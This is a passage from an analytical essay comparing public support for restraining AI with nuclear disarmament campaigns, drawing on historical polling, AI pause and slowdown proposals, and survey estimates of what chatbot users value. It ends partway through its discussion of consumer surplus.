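# Everyday consumer benefits of AI as an obstacle nuclear weapons campaigners never faced

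## The argument and the two kinds of campaign it compares

Campaigners against nuclear weapons and campaigners for slowing artificial intelligence (AI) both want governments to hold back a technology that they think could kill enormous numbers of people. Households never used nuclear missiles, which sat in silos or submarines, and most of the people they protected or threatened never saw one. By contrast, many people have a chatbot, a program that answers questions and does tasks in everyday language, on their phones and use it daily. OpenAI released the best-known one, ChatGPT, in autumn 2022. It gained a million users in days and 100 million in months, as Klyman and Piliero recount in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024).

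That contrast is the basis of an argument that AI is, in one respect, harder to restrain than nuclear weapons were. To restrain a technology is to stop, slow or cap its development or its spread. The argument has four premises:

1. Nuclear weapons gave ordinary people no direct benefit.
2. AI tools give many people benefits they value.
3. People who value a technology are less willing to see it restrained.
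4. The restraint AI campaigners want would cost people those benefits.

If all four hold, AI campaigners face an obstacle that nuclear campaigners did not.

This conclusion concerns a single obstacle and leaves open which campaign is harder overall. Nuclear campaigners faced other difficulties, since they were asking governments to limit or give up weapons they relied on for national defence. The premises also need different kinds of support. Surveys and experiments can test whether valuing a technology makes people less willing to restrain it. Whether users would lose anything under restraint depends on what AI campaigners ask for, which varies a great deal.

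### Direct, public and perceived benefit

A direct benefit is something a person gets from using a product, such as saved time, convenience or a lower price. Someone who uses a chatbot to turn rough notes into a job application gets a direct benefit, and would notice if it were gone the next time they applied.

A public benefit is a good that people think everyone in a country shares, whether or not they use anything themselves. The usual example is security from attack. Defenders of nuclear weapons claimed that the weapons provided it, because fear of retaliation would keep an enemy from striking. The argument's opening premise does not contradict that claim. A voter who believed that the bomb kept the peace had a reason to defend it without ever having used it.

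AI's defenders claim public benefits too. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). So AI campaigners probably face a version of the old national security objection as well as the new one about tools people use every day.

A perceived benefit is what people believe a technology gives them or society, which may differ from what it actually gives. The difference matters because voters act on their beliefs. Many advocates of a halt to new AI models say it would leave every existing chatbot running. Even if they are right, users who believed they were about to lose their chatbot would still oppose the halt. Campaigners would still face this obstacle, though a better explanation might remove it.

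### What the nuclear campaigns demanded

Large organised protests against the bomb began in the late 1950s, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were testing hydrogen bombs in the open air and parents were worried about radioactive fallout in milk. In 1957 a group of Americans founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). At first it demanded only that all countries stop testing nuclear weapons, which would have left existing arsenals in place. SANE got part of what it wanted in 1963, when the three powers agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, though they continued testing underground.

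The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which began in Britain in 1958, went further and came to support unilateral disarmament, meaning that Britain should give up its nuclear weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. CND drew large crowds to its Easter marches between London and the weapons establishment at Aldermaston, but Britain has kept its nuclear weapons.

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, drafted the proposal for a nuclear freeze. It called on both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, along with new missiles and aircraft designed to deliver them. The two countries would have kept tens of thousands of existing warheads. In June 1982 about a million people rallied in New York, many of them in support of the freeze. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the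 following year, though many supporters attached conditions about Soviet behaviour. Neither government adopted the freeze.

The last and most sweeping demand was for a ban. In July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations for a Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose members may not develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use them. The treaty took effect in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

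A test ban, a freeze or even complete abolition of nuclear weapons would not have taken away anything people used at home. Some households did live off weapons contracts and might have lost wages under a freeze, but those wages were income from making weapons rather than a benefit of using them.

Nuclear technology was also used in power stations, but campaigners could oppose the bomb without opposing nuclear power. Klyman and Piliero point out that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which the partner receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium itself. They find no such separation between civilian and weapons uses in AI, where a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The lack of that separation seems to me the deeper difference between the two cases.

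The same AI product brings both the benefit and the danger, so campaigners have had to look for another way to separate what they oppose from what they accept.

### What the AI campaigns demand

Most of them draw the line between today's models and stronger ones. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. It also stated that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general, and it looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which people enjoyed the systems that already existed.

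The letter also listed precedents for pausing a technology: human cloning, altering the human germline, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. None of these was a product that millions of people used every day, so the list does little to answer the argument about consumer benefits. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures but did not secure a pause. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

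PauseAI, a campaign group that started the same year, wants a pause without a fixed end. In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI (2024) asks for a treaty among all members of the United Nations and an international agency to enforce it. Developers could train a general-purpose system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. A model would count as more powerful if it met any one of three tests:

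- it has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations;
- its developers expect it to outperform GPT-4.

Narrow systems, such as software that spots cancer in medical images, would be exempt. But the agency would also have to approve the release of models for use, so the proposal would affect consumers more directly than the 2023 letter's would have.

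The next big demand came in autumn 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, a technology that nobody yet used. The institute defines it as AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes several signatories who want useful AI tools and object only to the race to go beyond them. One signatory, Beatrice Fihn, led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the 2017 treaty.

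In 2026 people inside the AI companies joined in, with milder requests. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees signed in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, should that become necessary. It did not call for a halt.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, called for a slowdown in AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed him the same day, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*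 (Berkowitz, 2026).

At the end of September, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

Protesters wanted more than either. On 20 October a coalition that included National Nurses United and the Women's March held a national walkout, advertised in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters demanded regulation by Congress and a freeze on rapid AI development, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). The slogan echoes the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, but that campaign listed the activities it wanted stopped.

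By the end of November, the companies and the campaigners were clearly far apart. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic did promise to wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it in research to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, and Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, scorned the new offer as barely slowing down. He had already compared the September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down when he ought to stop.

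These differences matter for the fourth premise because a user would hardly notice a 14-day wait inside a laboratory, but might miss out on years of improvements under an open-ended halt to stronger models.

### Restraint and safety regulation

Safety regulation sets rules for how people make or use a technology without limiting its spread. The six-month halt proposed in 2023 was a form of restraint, because nobody could have trained a stronger model, however carefully they did it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a form of safety regulation that would treat powerful models much as the United States treats aircraft. Independent testers would check them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. AI companies could release as many models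 as passed, just as airlines may fly as many certified aircraft as they like.

A safety requirement is hard to distinguish from a ban when nobody can meet it. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the 2025 statement, says in Hardin that it is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. He is right about its form, but a requirement that no developer can yet meet works in practice as a halt until somebody meets it. PauseAI openly accepts that if such systems turn out to be impossible to make safe, nobody should ever train them. Both demands therefore count as restraint. A speed limit of the kind Amodei wants also counts, though it is a much weaker form.

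A chatbot user may want AI regulated but oppose a pause, just as a driver may favour compulsory seat belts but oppose any cap on the number of cars. Support for "regulation" in general is therefore weak evidence of support for a pause.

### How an obstacle affects a campaign

An obstacle may force campaigners to find more supporters, money or time, or to settle for a smaller demand. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. A politician in that position acts when enough constituents press for action. If people who like their chatbots are slower to write letters or join marches, campaigners must recruit more widely to produce the same pressure.

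AI safety campaigns have started small. By PauseAI's account, it had spent under $600,000 over three years, and the largest AI safety protest up to that point drew 300 people in London. The freeze campaign drew on decades of anti-nuclear organising, while AI protest is only a few years old, so it would be a mistake to attribute the gap between the London crowd and the one in New York in 1982 to the appeal of chatbots.

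Movements have overcome material interests before. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, cites the British campaign against slavery, which succeeded even though slavery was deeply embedded in the economy and extremely costly to abolish. Abolitionists founded their committee in 1787, then took two decades to end the British slave trade and roughly three more to end slavery in most of the empire. That is too long for campaigners who expect dangerous AI within a few years.

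Abolitionists also had to deal with a household good, the slave-grown sugar that people in Britain put in their tea, and in the early 1790s they persuaded a great many families to stop buying it. A consumer product can give people a reason to resist restraint, but they can also boycott it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* lists customers among the people with the most leverage over AI companies, alongside workers, investors and voters. Opponents of nuclear weapons could march, vote and refuse to work on the bomb, but they had no consumer product to boycott.

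## Nuclear weapons and the promise of security

For decades, governments told voters that nuclear weapons were protecting them, and most voters in the United States and Britain believed it, at least in part. This casts doubt on the argument's opening premise that nuclear weapons gave ordinary people no direct benefit, even though people had no everyday use for them.

### The case for deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to punish the attacker. With nuclear weapons the reasoning runs as follows:

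1. A government that is considering an attack compares what it would gain with what it would lose.
2. The country it has in mind owns nuclear weapons, and enough of them would survive a surprise attack to hit back. Submarines are the usual way to ensure this, because an enemy has great trouble finding them.
3. Hitting back would destroy the attacker's cities, a loss far greater than anything it could win.
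4. The attacker thinks there is a real chance that the other side would hit back.
5. So it does not attack.

To put the same reasoning in algebra, let G be the gain the attacker hopes for, L the loss it would suffer from retaliation, and p its own estimate of the probability of retaliation. The expected loss from attacking exceeds the hoped-for gain whenever G is smaller than p × L. Because L is so large, this can be true even when p is small. If L is a thousand times G, even a 1% chance of retaliation makes the expected loss ten times the gain.

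If a country disarms alone and no ally would retaliate on its behalf, the probability of retaliation (p) falls to zero and attackers are no longer deterred, which is why disarming appears to remove the country's protection. A freeze on both sides leaves p and the loss from retaliation (L) about the same. So does a large cut on both sides, since a few hundred surviving warheads would still ruin either country.

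Critics have doubted nearly every step of the argument for deterrence. They argue that a false radar warning can start a war nobody chose, that a leader in a crisis may not weigh gains and losses at all, and that a country's missiles give its enemy a reason to target it. The American peace movement of the 1980s emphasized these objections. *Political Mobilization and the Peace Movement in 1980s U. S. Society* points out that the movement and civil defence planners both argued in terms of security but reached different conclusions.

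### A benefit that nobody could feel or refuse

A chatbot user who gets a letter written in two minutes has seen the benefit of AI. The claimed benefit of nuclear deterrence was that it prevented a war, but that war might not have happened anyway, since Soviet leaders may never have wanted to invade Western Europe. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the bomb, so people had to take its benefit largely on trust, and their belief in it shifted with the news.

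Coward (1987), in *Attitudes to Nuclear Defence*, traces this through four decades of British polls. In August 1945, 52% of respondents thought the atomic bomb made wars less likely and 12% thought more likely. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet test, the pollsters asked what difference it made that Russia had the bomb, and 35% said it made wars more likely and 22% less likely.

A person who dislikes chatbots can ignore them even if the neighbours use them all day, but nobody could opt out of nuclear deterrence. A British pacifist in 1960 had the protection of Britain's bombs, and the risk from any Soviet weapon aimed at Britain in return, whether they wanted it or not. Opponents of the bomb could change this only through politics, which gave them a strong motive to campaign. Because the protection was shared, they were also asking to take it away from their neighbours, most of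 whom wanted to keep it.

Most of those neighbours did not like the bomb for its own sake. According to Coward, 74% of Britons in March 1954 thought an agreement to ban it was desirable, and a month later 52% said the bomb made war less likely. These answers are compatible if people wanted the bomb mainly because somebody else had one. By contrast, an hour saved by software is worth the same to its user whatever rival countries do.

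### American opinion on bomb tests

Bomb tests put radioactive fallout in households' food, which was close to the opposite of a direct benefit. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, reviewed more than 500 surveys on nuclear weapons and foreign policy and concluded that fallout mostly had not turned Americans against testing. This suggests that personal stakes did not settle people's views on nuclear weapons.

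In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of its crew later died. The next month 71% of Americans favoured going ahead with such tests. The share who could explain fallout rose from 17% in 1955 to 56% in 1961, and by 1957, 52% thought it was dangerous. Yet 61% of the public in 1961 did not think the air contained enough radiation to be a danger. In polls between 1958 and 1963, only about 10% to 20% gave fallout as their reason for wanting tests to stop or for supporting a treaty.

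*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes a national fallout scare in the same period. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Graham thinks historians mistook the marches, editorials and petitions of a small, active minority for the mood of the country. But asking people for their main reason leaves out their other concerns, and someone who worried about fallout in their children's milk might still have told an interviewer that they wanted peace.

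What made a large difference was whether the Soviet Union would stop as well. In 1955 interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should continue its hydrogen bomb tests or stop them now. They then asked those who wanted to continue whether it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia, to sign an agreement to stop. Graham combines the two answers:

| View of American hydrogen bomb tests, mid-1950s | Share of the public |
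|---|---|
| Stop now, without waiting for an agreement | 15% |
| Stop if all countries agree to, otherwise continue | 50% |
| Continue, and reject an agreement | 27% |
| No opinion | 8% |

Campaigners could therefore count on about one American in seven to support a halt by the United States alone. Nearly two in three would have supported an agreement, assuming, as Graham does, that those who wanted to stop at once would also have accepted a treaty.

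Support for a test ban that also bound the Soviet Union still averaged 67% between the mid-1950s and 1963, even though most people wanted American testing to continue in the meantime. Distrust of the Soviet Union explains much of this. In a Minnesota poll in April 1957, 87% said they could not count on Russia to stop testing if the United States did. After the Soviet Union resumed tests in 1961 and President Kennedy followed, 89% in another poll backed him.

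Graham harshly criticizes campaigners for badly misreading these numbers. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, proposed stopping large hydrogen bomb tests, but he either called for the United States to stop alone or didn't make clear that the Soviet Union would have to stop too. Anti-nuclear groups emphasized fallout and asked for a pause in testing, which few Americans wanted, when a large majority already supported a treaty.

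### Why the freeze was popular

By the 1980s the organisers of the nuclear freeze had learned to include the Soviet Union in their demand. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, which opposes the freeze, quotes the original text's call for a "mutual freeze". The resolution that Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield took to Congress asked for a freeze that both sides could verify, according to TIME's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*. Both versions left existing warheads in place, so the threat of retaliation would have remained.

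Americans' support for a nuclear freeze depended heavily on whether it was mutual. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) reports that in a New York Times/CBS poll that year, 72% supported freezing the US and Soviet arsenals at their existing levels, but only 30% would have supported a freeze that allowed the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength.

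The 30% figure is weaker evidence than it looks that people liked the freeze because it left deterrence alone. Adding an unpleasant consequence to a question lowers support for almost anything. A modest Soviet lead also would not have ended deterrence, since American submarines could still have destroyed the Soviet Union. Respondents who turned against the freeze at the prospect of such a lead probably wanted equality with the Soviets. *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, a review of polling from the period, describes growing concern about Soviet goals and military power, which may have made people warier of agreements between the two countries.

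Proposals that would have weakened or ended nuclear deterrence but bound both sides provide a better test. If people mainly wanted to keep the threat of retaliation, they should have opposed these proposals, but most respondents supported them. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* (1982) cites a Gallup poll in which over three quarters of Americans favoured cutting both arsenals by half. In October 1949, according to Graham, 57% of Americans would have accepted international control of atomic energy even if it meant that every country, including their own, destroyed all its bombs. In February 1955, by Coward's account, large majorities approved of an East-West agreement to ban the manufacture of all atomic weapons: 87% in France, 85% in West Germany, 80% in Italy and 71% in Britain.

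So the freeze probably gained more support from being mutual than from leaving deterrence intact. People may also have found it easier to approve of an agreement on total abolition because they doubted it would ever happen. Still, they were plainly willing to consider giving up nuclear weapons if the other side had to give them up too.

Fear of war also helped. *Public mood* (Yankelovich and Doble, 1984) found that Americans had come to think the United States could neither win nor survive a nuclear war, and that they no longer saw the Soviets in black and white. It took this as a sign that the public was ready for more far-reaching agreements. But the same fear could also lead people to support deterrence, since anyone who dreads nuclear war has reason to want whatever seems to prevent it.

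Opponents of the freeze saw its weak point and attacked it as if it were unilateral. President Reagan called it "disadvantageous" and even dangerous, and said the Soviets had a margin of superiority, a claim that The Texas Observer (1982) disputed. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said that agreeing to a freeze then would invite a nuclear attack. The Heritage Foundation argued that the freeze rested on the belief that deterrence is immoral, and that this belief led logically to unilateral disarmament. These attacks misdescribed what most supporters wanted, but they were good tactics because they shifted the argument from a popular demand to an unpopular one.

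Reagan also backed a rival Senate resolution that borrowed the word "freeze". As TIME explained, it would not have limited new weapons until the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their arsenals together.

These attacks had some success. Freeze supporters won votes in eight states in November 1982, but TIME reported that 39% of Americans in a poll soon afterwards agreed with Reagan that foreign Communists had duped the movement's leaders. The share who thought the country had enough nuclear weapons "to protect ourselves" had fallen from 71% to 59%.

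Americans still preferred to act jointly with the Soviet Union after Reagan's first term. In April 1986, after the Soviet Union had halted its nuclear tests, 56% of Americans wanted to join the halt and 35% did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Back Atom Test Ban*. Support was lower among people who thought losing nuclear strength posed a greater risk of war than the arms race did.

### Britain, where a major party proposed to disarm alone

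British voters had a starker choice, because CND had wanted Britain to disarm by itself since the late 1950s. Gallup asked about this for nearly thirty years, usually as giving up the bomb "even if other countries did not do so". In Coward's table of results, opponents outnumbered supporters every time. Support started at 22% in February 1958, rose to 33% in May 1960 and fell to 21% by October 1961. It was 20% in May 1983, with 73% against, and peaked at 34% in January 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating to remove missiles from Europe.

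The poll of May 1983 came weeks before a general election in which the Labour Party's manifesto promised unilateral nuclear disarmament. *The nuclear weapons issue in the 1983 British general election* explains that new environmentalist parties often took up the nuclear issue elsewhere in Western Europe, but in Britain it divided the established parties from each other. Labour won 28% of the vote, its lowest share since 1918. The party had also split two years earlier and the government had recently won the Falklands War, so the defeat can't be attributed to Labour's nuclear policy alone, but the party still abandoned that policy in 1989.

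British voters felt much less protected by American nuclear weapons than by their own. Britain had bought Polaris missiles from the United States and carried them on British submarines, and it had also agreed to host American nuclear-armed cruise missiles. A 1984 survey cited by Coward found that 38% of people thought American missiles on British soil made the country safer and 48% thought they made it less safe. For Britain's own missiles, the figures were 60% and 29%.

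In deterrence theory, British and American missiles both threaten an attacker with retaliation, but the British public also cared who controlled them. In February 1983, 89% wanted Britain and the United States to have joint control over firing cruise missiles, and in the spring of 1984 about two thirds did not trust the American government to ask Britain before launching from British soil. In 1967, 69% disapproved of the idea of giving up Britain's own bomb and relying on the American one for protection. Some of what people valued was clearly independence and standing in the world, which, like security, are benefits that a country shares.

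British opinion on cruise missiles shifted in the early 1980s. Ipsos' *Cruise missiles*, a collection of polls by the British firm MORI, shows 59% against American nuclear weapons in Britain in October 1981, an almost even split on cruise in May 1983, and a slim majority against it by late October that year. The wording varied, so comparing these results is risky. But MORI asked the same question about "American-controlled" missiles in September and at the end of October 1983, and support fell from 45% to 38%. Between those polls, CND held a huge march, and the United States invaded Grenada, a Commonwealth country, over Margaret Thatcher's objections. Either event could have changed people's minds, and the invasion is unlikely to have reassured those who worried about who controlled the missiles.

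The wording of a poll could reverse its apparent result. In the same month that Gallup found 73% against giving up the bomb, 62% said they would prefer a defence policy that did not rely on nuclear weapons. As Coward observes, people may have taken that question as a description of an ideal world. In 1985 CND and a group opposed to it each commissioned a poll and got opposite results, as the journalist Charles Laurence reported. Julian Lewis, for the opponents, complained that CND's question implied that keeping nuclear weapons meant using them, while Meg Beresford of CND complained that the Lewis question implied a threat from Russian missiles.

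Both complaints were reasonable. Mentioning use reminds respondents of the weapon's horror, while mentioning Russian missiles reminds them of the reason for having it. In *Bruce's Tribe*, Rai collected 24 British polls from 1954 to 2015 and found that support for unilateral disarmament ranged from 15% to 59%, depending on how pollsters worded the question. Support fell below 20% in only three polls, so unilateralists were a minority but usually a substantial one.

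### Recent polls in Germany and Japan

Belief in the benefit can still change quickly. In a 2018 survey for the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, majorities in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted the United States to remove the nuclear bombs it keeps in those countries. Russia looked much more dangerous after it launched its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By June, 52% of Germans in a poll for the broadcaster ARD wanted the American bombs to stay.

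Japan has relied on American nuclear protection for decades, and its government refuses to join the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. But when the political scientists Jonathan Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog surveyed the Japanese public in 2019, about three quarters wanted Japan to join. Support was lower in groups that first read arguments against the treaty, including arguments about national security, but the arguments did not turn a majority against joining. Memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki surely influenced these views, so the result may not carry over to other countries. Still, it shows that people can live under a nuclear guarantee for most of their lives without becoming attached to it.

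### Attempts to give the atom a civilian use

American officials knew that the atom had a poor public image, and they tried to link it to benefits people could picture. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that governments give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would put it to use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The United States later supplied research reactors and training to dozens of countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. Over the same years, the American stockpile grew by thousands of warheads.

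The promised benefits would come from reactors and radioactive isotopes, so a voter could welcome them and still oppose the bomb, but many people thought the two were connected. In July 1957, 60% of Americans believed bomb tests were necessary to develop nuclear power for peaceful purposes, according to Graham. Just before that poll, Eisenhower had been inclined to accept a Soviet proposal to suspend testing for two or three years. Scientists from the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built America's bombs, talked him out of it. They said they needed more tests to develop a "clean" bomb with less fallout, to improve battlefield weapons for Europe, and to perfect nuclear explosives for peaceful uses.

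The commission set up Project Plowshare in 1957 to work on those peaceful explosives. A nuclear explosive buried at the right depth throws the earth above it outwards and leaves a crater. A row of craters makes a canal, and craters beside the sea fill with water and make a harbour.

The first big scheme was Project Chariot, a proposed harbour at Cape Thompson in north-west Alaska, about thirty miles from the Iñupiat village of Point Hope. The physicist Edward Teller and colleagues at the Livermore weapons laboratory promoted it from 1958. An early version called for explosives totalling 2.4 megatons, about 160 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Ice closes that coast for most of the year, and Alaskan businesspeople could not see what anyone would ship from there, so the planners began to describe the project as an experiment.

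The villagers objected. Biologists working for the commission also found that tundra lichen was already absorbing fallout from earlier weapons tests, that caribou ate the lichen, and that the villagers ate the caribou. The commission shelved Chariot in 1962. That July it tested the method in the Nevada desert instead, where a single explosion dug a crater roughly 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep and sent fallout across several states. The 1963 test ban treaty outlawed any explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, which made nuclear digging very hard to do legally.

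Plowshare turned to freeing natural gas from underground rock. The gas was slightly radioactive and never reached household customers. The programme ended in 1977 after 27 tests, without digging a harbour or a canal.

Plowshare was the closest nuclear explosives came to offering civilians something useful. If it had worked, people would have had a reason besides the Soviet threat to defend bomb tests, although losing a public work such as a harbour would hardly disrupt a family's life the next day. It didn't work, but the promise of civilian uses gave the weapons laboratories an argument against a test ban years before they had any results.

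### Jobs in weapons towns

A few places had a more tangible stake. Towns grew up around weapons plants and laboratories such as Hanford in Washington State and Los Alamos in New Mexico. In north-west England, the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness was expected to build the submarines for Trident, the missile that would replace Polaris. Barrow's Labour member of parliament, Albert Booth, lost his seat in 1983, but Labour lost many seats that year, so the shipyard may not have been the reason.

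Wages from nuclear weapons work are more concrete than deterrence, and workers notice at once when they stop. But these wages mattered to only a small part of the electorate, and workers could earn them at the same shipyard by building something else.

### How much of the premise survives

Nuclear weapons gave ordinary people no direct benefit, and attempts to invent one failed. But campaigners were still asking people to give up something they valued, because most Americans and Britons thought the bomb protected them and resisted losing that protection. In polls, between a seventh and a third of the public usually supported unilateral disarmament or a unilateral halt to testing.

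The premise should therefore be narrowed. Nuclear weapons did offer a benefit, but it was a public one, and people valued it mainly because an enemy was armed too. Campaigners who asked both sides to act at once could answer the main objection without persuading anyone that deterrence was a myth, and they often won the support of two thirds of the public or more. That support was not enough to make either government adopt the freeze, but public attachment to the bomb was no longer the obstacle.

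The direct benefits of AI to consumers do not depend on an enemy in this way. A treaty that bound China as firmly as the United States would address much of the security objection to slowing AI, but people who expected to lose a tool they use every day would still have a reason to oppose it.

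## What chatbots are worth to the people who use them

The argument's second premise, that AI tools give many people benefits they value, can be tested. Researchers can ask chatbot users how much a month of access is worth to them, and can even take the chatbots away for a while. The benefits of nuclear weapons were harder to study, because nobody could rerun the Cold War without the bomb to find out what it had prevented.

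### Who uses chatbots, and what for

In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February. They found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, when the question was slightly different. About a quarter of all adults used one every day, and 4% said they used one almost constantly.

The most common use of chatbots was searching for information, which 42% of adults did. Among people with jobs, 38% used them for tasks at work. A quarter of adults used them for fun, about as many for making or editing images and videos, and a fifth for medical advice. Fewer used them for emotional support (10%) or companionship (4%).

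Three in ten adults told Pew that chatbots helped their productivity, and 28% said chatbots helped keep them informed. Only 5% reported harm in each case. These percentages include the half of adults who never use chatbots, so about 60% of users reported a gain in productivity. People were more divided about creativity, with 21% of adults reporting help and 11% harm. Only 8% thought chatbots made them happier, and slightly more people thought chatbots hurt their relationships than thought chatbots improved them.

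Use at work is also uneven in a way the totals don't show. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do, even among people doing very similar jobs.

### Why spending is a poor guide

Very few people pay for AI services. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, examined card transactions by 174 million American consumers and found that 2.9% were paying for at least one of the four main services in April 2026, nearly all of them on plans costing $30 a month or less. CBS News quotes an economist at the bank PNC, which put the share of households paying for AI at 2%, compared with roughly 25% of consumers who pay for streaming. According to PNC, 5% of households spend money on sports betting apps.

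Kirby Plessas, whom Michigan Public (2026) interviewed, spends $40 a month on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Outside work, she has used chatbots to plan family parties, adjust cocktail recipes and find the fault in a broken wine cooler. But she thinks the free versions are good enough for most people. If she is right, subscription spending measures only the value the paid version adds to the free one, and someone who pays nothing may still value chatbots a great deal.

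Economists measure that value as consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its user minus what the user pays for it. If you would pay up to $5 for a coffee that costs $3, your surplus is $2. When a product is free, all of its value to the user is surplus, and none of it shows up in sales figures.

To measure the surplus from something people already have, researchers usually ask about willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give it up. They could instead ask what people would pay to keep it, but the answers tend to be lower, partly because people dislike losing what they have and partly because nobody can pay more than they can afford. Willingness to accept suits the political question too. A voter who thinks that campaigners are coming for their chatbot is thinking about a loss. (A model that nobody has used yet is a different matter.)

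The payment someone would accept to give up a paid product is already net of its price. Someone who gives up a $20 subscription saves $20, so they would accept less than if they had been using it for free.

### The survey

The fullest estimate for AI comes from Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*. They asked American users of generative AI whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and could only answer yes or no. After removing careless or suspicious answers, the researchers had 1,491 people from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026.

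A yes to $50 shows only that the tools are worth $50 a month or less to that person. But because chance decided who saw which offer, the groups are comparable, and the share who refused at each price traces out a demand curve. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, called a logit, through the answers:

share accepting an offer of p dollars = 1 / (1 + (m/p)^b)

Here m is the median, the offer that half of users would accept, and b sets how quickly acceptance rises as the offer grows. If p equals m, m/p is 1 and the formula gives one half.

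The average valuation is the sum, over every dollar from zero to $500, of the share of people who would refuse that amount to give up the tools. A person who values them at $50 a month would refuse every offer below $50, and so adds one refusal at each dollar up to that point. The researchers stopped at $500 because that was their highest offer, although 12% of people refused even that.

They multiplied the mean by the number of users aged 18 to 64 and by twelve months to get a national total. The last row of the table shows the same calculation using the median.

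| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
| Mean × users × 12 | $116 billion | $172 billion |
| Median × users × 12 | $4 billion | $16 billion |

The total rose by $56 billion in eight months. Higher valuations alone would have added about $31 billion, and extra users alone about $19 billion. The remaining $5 billion or so comes from applying the higher valuation to the extra users.

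Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which updates the survey, put the total at $183 billion a year in July 2026. Unlike the earlier growth, the increase since March came entirely from new users, while the average valuation fell slightly. Even if existing users value chatbots as much as before, the average may have fallen because people who took them up late value them less.

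### A minority holds most of the value

The correct total is $172 billion, because the sum of everyone's valuations depends on the mean. The total would be $16 billion if every user valued the tools as much as the median user does. The two figures differ because a small number of people value the tools very highly.

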